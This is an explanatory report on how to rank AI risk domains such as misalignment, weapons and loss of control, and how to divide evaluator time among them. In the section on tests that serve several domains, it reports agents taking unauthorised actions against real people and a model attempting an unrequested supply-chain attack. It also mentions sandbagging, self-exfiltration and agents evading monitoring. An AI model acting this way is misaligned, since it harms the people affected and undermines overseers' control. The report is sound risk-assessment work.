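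OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company's safeguards differ by stage, from isolated test environments during research to protection against misuse after release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new definition of severe harm by the end of that month. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic is considering a policy update meant to preserve human control over the development of advanced models. Anthropic also acknowledged that it hadn't always recognised sharp accelerations promptly and might fail to do so again.

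### A capped scale in use

The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues is the fullest use of a capped scale for AI. It used the Delphi method, which repeats an anonymous survey so that people can learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior. The experts gave ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own. In all, 214 experts completed the three rounds.

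In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm for the next five years, for each domain in which they had relevant knowledge. The two lowest levels are "negligible" and "minor". "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" harm goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm, the top level, starts at a million deaths or $100 billion and has no upper limit. The scale covers ten areas of harm, including physical harm, infrastructure, the environment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy.

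The experts rated each domain twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The table shows the five domains with the highest average severity, plus AI misalignment, which covers AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Saeri and colleagues report that the measures would lower the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by 8 percentage points, to 9%, which implies a chance of about 17% without them.

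| Domain | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm in five years | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |
| AI misalignment | no higher than 3.44 | about 17% | 9% |

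False information ranks above misalignment, although the experts thought it less likely to cause a catastrophe, because the average treats the levels of harm as equally spaced numbers. A domain with a 20% chance of catastrophic harm and an 80% chance of negligible harm averages 1.8, so it ranks below a domain that is certain to cause minor harm, which averages 2.0. Minor harm on this scale means no casualties, so the second domain has no expected deaths, while the first has at least 200,000 if its catastrophes are the lethal kind.

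The chance of catastrophic harm is therefore the better column to rank by, but it is hard to interpret too. Eighteen of the 24 domains have at least a 10% chance, so a 10% threshold would exclude only six. The differences between the leading domains are also small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the 17% estimate for misalignment.

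The scale also puts very different events at the same level. Saeri and colleagues warn that the descriptions of a level may not be equivalent across areas of harm, and the thresholds in use support this, since they imply very different dollar values per person. California's law treats 50 people killed or injured like $1 billion of damage, or $20 million per person. In the Delphi study, a million deaths and $100 billion are both enough for the top level, or $100,000 per death. At the $7 million per life in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, a million deaths would equal a loss of $7 trillion, 70 times the study's financial threshold. An expert who expected very costly cyberattacks could therefore give the weapons and cyberattacks domain a high chance of catastrophe without expecting many people to die.

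The forecasting tournament suggests that most of these catastrophes would be far smaller than the example's pandemic. According to Saeri and colleagues, its participants put the chance that AI or another single cause kills more than 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The experts' 21% for weapons is 60 times the top of that range. Some of this gap comes from differences between the two groups rather than the size of catastrophe they were estimating, since the Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, some volunteered for the study, and experts in such surveys usually give higher estimates than superforecasters do.

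The broad scale helps with scoring permanent disempowerment because it counts global democratic collapse and authoritarian lock-in as catastrophic. An expert could therefore give a permanent loss of control the top score even if nobody died. But the study spreads that outcome over several domains, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and what MIT calls "loss of human agency and autonomy", in which people delegate key decisions to AI and may end up disempowered. Adding up the estimates for these domains wouldn't give a valid estimate for loss of control, because the same disaster could count in all of them.

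### Splitting the top level

A capped scale gives the wrong order if some domains' catastrophes are much more likely than others' to be existential. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 misalignment catastrophes ends in extinction, compared with 1 in 10,000 catastrophes from weapons and cyberattacks. The probability of extinction over five years is then

- 17% × 1/100 = 0.17% for misalignment;
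- 21% × 1/10,000 = 0.0021% for weapons and cyberattacks.

Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, which adds 13.9 million expected deaths to misalignment's score and 172,000 to the score for weapons. Each score also includes all the other catastrophes in the top level, and their contribution depends on how many people a typical one kills. The table gives the totals at M = 1.

| Deaths in a typical catastrophe short of extinction | Weapons and cyberattacks | AI misalignment |
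|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 380,000 | 14.1 million |
| 100 million | 21.2 million | 30.8 million |
| 820 million | 172 million | 152 million |

On the capped scale, weapons rank first by 21% to 17%. If a typical catastrophe kills a million people, splitting the level puts misalignment first, with 37 times as many expected deaths as weapons. This result counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations. Weapons rank first again only if a typical catastrophe kills more than about 330 million people. At the pandemic's toll of 820 million, misalignment would rank first only with an M above about 2.5.

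These shares are invented, and the result depends on them. If both domains had the same share, weapons would lead whatever the death toll. But there is some support for assuming that the shares differ. The superforecasters' medians implied that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 0.7% of pathogen catastrophes, a ratio of roughly 26 to 1. If the shares match that ratio, at 1 in 100 for misalignment and 1 in 2,600 for weapons, extinction adds about 660,000 to the weapons score instead of 172,000. Misalignment still leads in the first two rows.

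The result is less secure if misalignment leads to permanent disempowerment rather than extinction. If living people would regard disempowerment as a tenth as bad as their deaths, misalignment scores about 1.6 million in the first row, still four times the score for weapons. In the second row it scores 18.2 million, and weapons lead with 21.2 million. Anyone ranking the domains therefore needs to ask experts about three things that the capped scale combines: how likely a catastrophe is, how many people a typical one would kill, and how often it would lead to each of the two existential outcomes.

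### Adding a level for existential outcomes

The Torino scale, which astronomers use to rate the danger from asteroids from 0 to 10, already has a level of this kind. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen. Level 8 is for local destruction, level 9 for unprecedented regional devastation, and level 10 for a collision that could change the climate enough to threaten the future of civilization. Bostrom's 2013 paper contains a more general version, a grid that places risks by how many people and generations they affect and how badly, with existential risks in the extreme corner. None of the AI policies and laws described above has such a level.

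Adding a severity level for existential outcomes would make experts think about how they differ from other disasters, and a regulator could adopt one without committing to a numerical weight. But it would make very little difference if people still averaged the levels. If the Delphi scale had a sixth level, moving misalignment's 0.17% from level 5 to level 6 would raise its average severity by 0.0017, too little to show up in a score with two decimal places. Ranking every domain that could reach level 6 above all the others would be the opposite mistake, because even the smallest probability of an existential outcome would then put a domain above every domain without one, as in the most extreme form of fanaticism.

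To avoid both mistakes, the ranker has to give each level a value in deaths. The fifth level might count as 10 million deaths, for example, and the sixth as M times 8.2 billion. The ranker therefore still has to choose M, even though the extra level seemed to make that unnecessary.

Experts who distribute 100 points in whole numbers can't express a 0.17% chance and must choose between 0 and 1. An assessor could avoid this by asking first for the chance of a catastrophe, then for the chance that it would be existential if it happened. Because the wording of such questions can change people's answers by orders of magnitude, the assessor should ask for the second figure both as a percentage and as odds, and look into any large difference.

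### Testing separately for recovery

OpenAI's leaders have treated the loss of humanity's control as something no benefit could justify, rather than as a harm with a large weight. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They asked other developers to make the same commitment. The statement is public but not yet part of the company's framework. It does, however, address loss of control, which a count of deaths leaves out.

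A commitment like this needs a probability, because any work on very capable AI carries some chance of a permanent loss of control, and a developer who took the statement literally would have to stop. Altman and Brockman propose limits that can rise as safeguards improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor what their models do. To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to compare between companies, but it measures general ability, and two equally able models could differ greatly in how easily people can correct them.

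A ranker could apply a simpler test to every domain by asking whether survivors could rebuild and people could regain control of their future after the worst credible event. "Irremediable" is too loose a word, since every death is irremediable. A plain yes or no wouldn't be enough, because every domain could lead to an existential outcome through some chain of events. The ranker could flag a domain only if its total probability of an outcome without recovery is above a fixed level, such as 1 in a million over ten years.

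With the estimates used earlier, the test wouldn't flag the chemical or radiological attack, because even the higher estimate of its chance of setting off extinction was 1 in 2 million. It would flag the pandemic, at 1 in 10,000, and loss of control throughout its range. Ranking those two against each other still requires values for q and M. Unlike California's and OpenAI's thresholds, the test would also flag permanent disempowerment even if nobody died, if the ranker was willing to estimate its probability.

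## Dividing assessment effort between domains

Choosing values for q and M is enough to rank the domains, but not to decide how many weeks of assessment each should get. Evaluators may have already run every test they know for the top domain, while a useful test for a lower-ranked domain has never been run. Each week should go to the domain where the work would remove the most risk.

### What the next week is worth

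Testing lowers a risk only if somebody acts on the result. The value of a test is the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, times the chance that the test detects it, times the deaths that the response would prevent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could help someone make a pandemic pathogen, and a 60% chance that the test would detect this capability if the model had it. If the developer then added safeguards that prevented an expected 400,000 deaths, the test would prevent 0.2 × 0.6 × 400,000 = 48,000 deaths in expectation.

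Suppose the developer has already added those safeguards as a precaution. A positive result would then change nothing, so the test would have almost no value, even if the pandemic still ranks first. A week spent trying to break the safeguards would be more useful. A test's value also depends on who receives the result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models, has no regulatory power, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its findings therefore reduce risk only if developers or ministers choose to act on them.

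How much is already known about a domain affects the value of a week of assessment in two opposite ways. A job advert from AISI describes risk models for loss of control as far less developed than those for cybersecurity or for chemical and biological weapons. Early work on loss of control may therefore teach evaluators a lot. But without a risk model, they don't know which capability to test for, so the first weeks may produce no test results.

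A test with too small a budget might find nothing and so reassure people about an AI model that a better-funded test would have shown to be dangerous. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model, assumes that more sensitive tests cost more and that test results give only a lower bound on how dangerous the AI model is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability.

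Extra spending on a test eventually stops helping. When AISI and the security firm Irregular varied the budgets for difficult cyber tasks, the cost per success first fell and then rose. The theory is that extra steps eventually go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing. It saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks such as mathematics problems, but these results don't include tests for dangerous capabilities. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single rare success may be what evaluators are looking for.

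These savings matter because assessors can run out of money before they run out of time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks.

### One hundred evaluator-weeks

To turn scores into a budget, a ranker has to assume how quickly the returns to testing diminish. Rankers commonly assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that this is often roughly right for a problem of unknown difficulty. For example, someone with no idea how hard a problem is might think it as likely to take between one and two weeks as between ten and twenty. Cotton-Barratt's *Part 4* (2015) extends the argument to fields with many unrelated problems and supports it with data on drug approvals and other research. It doesn't draw on AI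 testing, so logarithmic returns are only an assumption here.

Let S be a domain's score, w the number of weeks it gets, and t its tractability, meaning the fraction of the score that evaluators remove each time they double the weeks. The benefit is then

S × t × log₂(w).

The benefit of spending one more week on a domain is proportional to S × t ÷ w. In the best division, this benefit is the same for every domain, since otherwise moving a week from one domain to another would remove more risk. This happens when the weeks given to each domain are proportional to its S × t.

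The table divides 100 evaluator-weeks between the events in the worked example. Here q is 0.1%, so loss of control and the pandemic have the same expected deaths. The tractability figures are illustrative, and loss of control gets the lower one because its tests are less developed.

| Event | Expected deaths | Tractability | Weeks at M = 1 | Weeks at M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or radiological attack | 1,000 | 2% | 20 minutes | 3.5 seconds |
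| Severe but survivable pandemic | 8.2 million | 2% | 66.7 | 0.2 (one day) |
| Extinction through loss of control | 8.2 million | 1% | 33.3 | 99.8 |

The chemical attack gets almost no assessment time even without extra weight for existential outcomes. A 67th week on the pandemic would reduce expected deaths by about 3,600, while eliminating the chemical attack would reduce them by only 1,000. Even if the attack had the highest score in its range and the other two had their lowest, it would get only two days. Arguing for a lower M therefore wouldn't help someone who wants more chemical testing.

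The extra weight instead reduces the pandemic's share of assessment time from 67 weeks to one day. The shift is also large with the superforecasters' q of 0.015%, where loss of control goes from 7 weeks to nearly 99. People who want to test for biological weapons have the most reason to care about M.

No useful test takes 20 minutes, and the formula doesn't hold for such small shares. The Global Priorities Project notes that returns aren't logarithmic when work has to start with a predictable, fixed amount of setup. If evaluators need two weeks to set up a chemical test, they should either spend at least two weeks on it or skip it, and on expected deaths alone they should skip it.

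### Reasons for a minimum share

Suppose an evaluator spends five weeks assessing the attack anyway. At M = 1, the same weeks spent on the other two domains would have reduced expected deaths by about 18,200. The attack's whole score is 1,000, so working on it can't make up for that loss. A minimum share for chemical weapons would therefore have to be justified by something the score doesn't measure.

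The most straightforward reason to assess a low-scoring domain is a legal duty to do so. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess chemical and radiological risks however low they score. Duties can also come from how a government divides its work. The British minister Kanishka Narayan said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that other departments set the thresholds for harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while AISI researches whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological ones. If AISI dropped chemical weapons because of their low score, those departments might have nobody to tell them what the models can do.

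Another possible reason is a decisive test that takes very little staff time. With these figures, even a test that eliminated the whole chemical risk would be worth less than a day and a half of evaluators' time. An automated set of questions that runs overnight might qualify, because it uses computing power but hardly any staff time.

An evaluator might also distrust the estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. This is a good reason to keep assessing a domain whose score could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but a weaker reason to keep assessing chemical weapons, because a century of chemical attacks gives some idea of how many people one can kill. There is more reason to doubt the tractability figures. If developers had already taken every precaution that further pathogen or loss-of-control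 tests could prompt, more weeks on those domains would remove almost no risk, so spending five weeks on chemical weapons instead would give up almost no risk reduction.

### Four rules for dividing the weeks

The simplest rule is to use one weighted list, as in the table above. It suits a private foundation or another organisation that can defend a single value of M and has some confidence in its estimates. But the division of effort can depend almost entirely on M, the number people disagree about most.

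A regulator without a mandate for a large M could rank by expected deaths and use existential potential only to break ties. At q = 0.1%, loss of control and the pandemic tie, so evaluators would assess loss of control first, which matters if a developer cuts the testing period short. But the regulator has to define a tie, and a broad definition can bring back the weight it wanted to avoid. If scores within a factor of ten count as tied, loss of control comes first whenever it has at least a tenth of the pandemic's score, which is the same order M = 10 would give.

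A third rule is to reserve a share of the weeks for each moral outlook and use that share in the way that is best by that outlook's standards. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, developed this approach for its grants and called it worldview diversification. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky describes a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. For example, he compares charities that prevent malaria with campaigns to free hens from cages. The campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's, but no good if hens don't suffer in a way that matters.

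Karnofsky recommends diversification when several worldviews are highly plausible and spending everything on one would bring strongly diminishing returns. He guesses that, for causes like these, ten times the money might do only twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and a tenth of the budget does one unit of good when spent on an ordinary one. Spending the whole budget on the best worldview then does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while dividing it equally does 5 + 9 = 14.

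This argument fails if one worldview is far better than the rest. With the same figures, concentrating beats an even spread once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, which could easily happen with an M of 1,000. Karnofsky accepts this limit but doubts that value can always be compared across worldviews. His second argument, which doesn't require such comparisons, is that people with different values might agree to share the money if they didn't yet know which of them would control most of it. Whoever ended up with the money would lose perhaps half of what they could otherwise have achieved, while everyone else would gain much more.

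In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), Karnofsky proposed dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews. The size of each bucket would depend on how credible the worldview is, how much is at stake if it is right, and fairness agreements between worldviews.

The three moral views used earlier to combine weights show how this could work for testing. The person-affecting view (M = 1) gets 40 weeks, the view that discounts life-years at 1% (M = 3) gets 30, and the view that counts all future lives equally (M of about 60,000) gets 30. Applying the formula separately to each view's weeks gives the pandemic about 39 weeks and loss of control 61. If each view's allocation also accounts for the other views' allocations, the split is 40 and 60. Reserved shares therefore keep the largest weight from crowding out biological testing, but they don't help with the chemical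 attack, because it ranks last under all three views.

The fourth rule gives every domain a minimum and divides the rest by score. It suits a public body that has to answer questions about any of its domains. Karnofsky's experience with grants suggests a practical minimum. He saw a huge benefit from having one full-time person on a cause, and quickly diminishing returns beyond a few supporting colleagues. But the rule works only with a short list of domains. A five-week minimum for each of the 24 domains in the survey by Saeri and colleagues would take 120 weeks. Anyone could also double the minimum for a domain by splitting that domain in two.

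| Rule, with q = 0.1% | Attack | Pandemic | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted list, M = 1,000 | 0 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| Expected deaths, existential potential breaks ties | 0 | 67 | 33, assessed first |
| Reserved shares for three moral views | 0 | 39 | 61 |
| Five-week minimum, the rest at M = 1 | 5 | 63 | 32 |

For a public evaluator with 100 weeks of assessment time, it seems best to do the minimum that the law requires first, then reserve shares of the remaining time for different moral views. An evaluator with only four weeks shouldn't divide them this way, because no share would be long enough to build a test. Karnofsky similarly didn't think diversification made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year.

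The table leaves out permanent disempowerment without mass death. The first three rules give it no time unless the ranker assigns it a value. With the earlier illustrative figures (a probability of 0.03%, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5) and a tractability of 1%, it would get about one week of the first budget at M = 1 and 13 weeks at M = 1,000.

### Tests that serve several domains

Evaluators can avoid part of this conflict by choosing work that helps in more than one domain. A method for detecting sandbagging makes negative results more trustworthy in evaluations of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. So does better elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do.

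Suppose a new tool makes every week of testing 10% more productive. Spending nine of the 100 weeks to build it is worthwhile, because the remaining 91 then achieve as much as 100.1 weeks would without it. This holds for any M, since the tool helps each domain in proportion to the weeks that domain gets, so people can agree to build it whatever their views about future generations.

Cyber tests can also provide evidence about loss of control. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. A model would also need cyber skills to copy itself out of a developer's computers, because it would have to get past their security. AISI planned in its research agenda for its cyber and autonomy researchers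 to test this ability together, and the two subjects now share a team, according to AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*.

Assessing several domains with the same method exposes them all to its errors. If the sandbagging test is wrong, evaluators may be wrong about every domain that relies on it, so some of the budget should go to separate checks.

### How evaluators divide their work

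The European Commission has published one of the few budgets divided by domain, for a 2025 tender seeking contractors to help its AI Office assess general-purpose models. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a guide by an adviser on EU procurement, lists the amounts.

| Part of the contract | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 2.0 | 22% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.8 | 20% |
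| Loss of control | 1.8 | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | 1.2 | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | 1.2 | 13% |
| Software for testing agents, for use across risks | 1.08 | 12% |

This looks like minimum coverage, since the largest risk gets less than twice as much funding as the smallest. The tender text, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks for similar work on all five risks: workshops to model the risk and set thresholds, private tests, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. It doesn't explain the amounts, which may reflect what the work costs rather than how the Commission ranks the risks. Because the categories put chemical and biological weapons under one budget, chemical testing doesn't have to compete for funding on its own score.

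AISI has more money but publishes less about how it divides its budget. It reports an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, names six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It also describes two strands of work that support all six: the science of evaluation and getting the best performance out of models.

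The agenda gives three considerations for choosing research areas: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government body is best placed to work on solutions. The third is close to tractability. The agenda covers models that try to escape human control permanently, but it gives no probabilities and adds no extra weight to an outcome that would end humanity's future.

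Ministers also influence how assessment effort is divided. When the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, Peter Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

AISI's publications are a poor guide to how it spends its time. Between January and late October 2026, its blog carried at least seven posts on models' cyber abilities but only two labelled as chemical or biological work. The agenda omits details of dual-use science because they are sensitive, so the difference may reflect secrecy rather than effort. AISI and its partners also run a programme that had raised £27 million by February 2026 for alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This money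 pays for research into solutions rather than for testing models.

An evaluator's current staff also affects what it can do next. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, more than 40 people work in the AI Office's safety unit, and most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Such a team will probably get more done in a week of cyber testing than in one spent on pathogens. That is a sensible reason to do more cyber testing this year, but over several years the office could hire biologists.

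### Signs that a ranking has gone wrong

A score that no evidence could change is the clearest warning sign. Suppose a team raises q when an agent breaks its rules, but leaves q unchanged when an agent behaves well because the agent might be hiding its intentions. Then q can only go up. A sceptic who dismisses every incident because people regained control afterwards has an estimate that no incident can raise. Before each test, evaluators should write down which results would raise the estimate, which would lower it, and by roughly how much. If they can't name any such result, they should spend the time on another test.

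Another sign is a domain that gets no time because it's hard to measure. Evaluators can skip a domain that scores low, but if it scores high and no test exists, they should spend some weeks working out how the harm would happen and what people could observe beforehand. Gradual disempowerment is especially easy to neglect because no single model causes it.

Evaluators can find other problems by recalculating the budget with two domains merged or with M changed from 3 to 5. If a small change moves most of the weeks to different domains, the ranking is less certain than it looks, and reserved shares or a minimum would be safer than a single list. It's also suspicious if the budget stays the same year after year while the test results change, or if no result has ever led a developer to delay a release or add a safeguard.

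### What to write down

A written record lets other people find these problems. Touzet and colleagues treat a risk model as a set of scenarios, each tracing the path from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of its likelihood and severity. A record of a budget decision needs to include those scenarios and the values and guesses used to convert them into weeks of assessment. The table shows what the entry for loss of control might contain if a regulator used the first budget above.

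| Item | Entry for loss of control |
|---|---|
| Events | Extinction after AI systems take control; permanent disempowerment has a separate entry |
| Probability | 0.1% over ten years, from a range of 0.01% to 1%; forecasters disagree |
| Existential weight | M = 1, because the regulator has no mandate for more; M = 10 would give 83 weeks |
| Tractability | 1% of the risk per doubling of weeks; a guess |
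| Share | 33 of 100 weeks, in proportion to score times tractability |
| Evidence that would change it | Agents evade monitoring in realistic tests (raise q); operators reliably detect and stop agents that try (lower q) |
| Decisions it could affect | Whether the developer may give the model access to its own code and computers |
| Responsibility | Who decided, who disagreed and why, and the date of the next review |

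The weight M and the reason for it should be recorded before anyone calculates the shares, so that nobody can choose M to get the budget they already wanted. The record should also list the domains that got no assessment time, with the reason for each.

An evaluator that has to keep some of this secret can still show it to an outside reviewer. In October 2025 the British government paid SaferAI, where most of Touzet's co-authors work, about £63,500 for the *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*. That is about 0.1% of AISI's annual budget.
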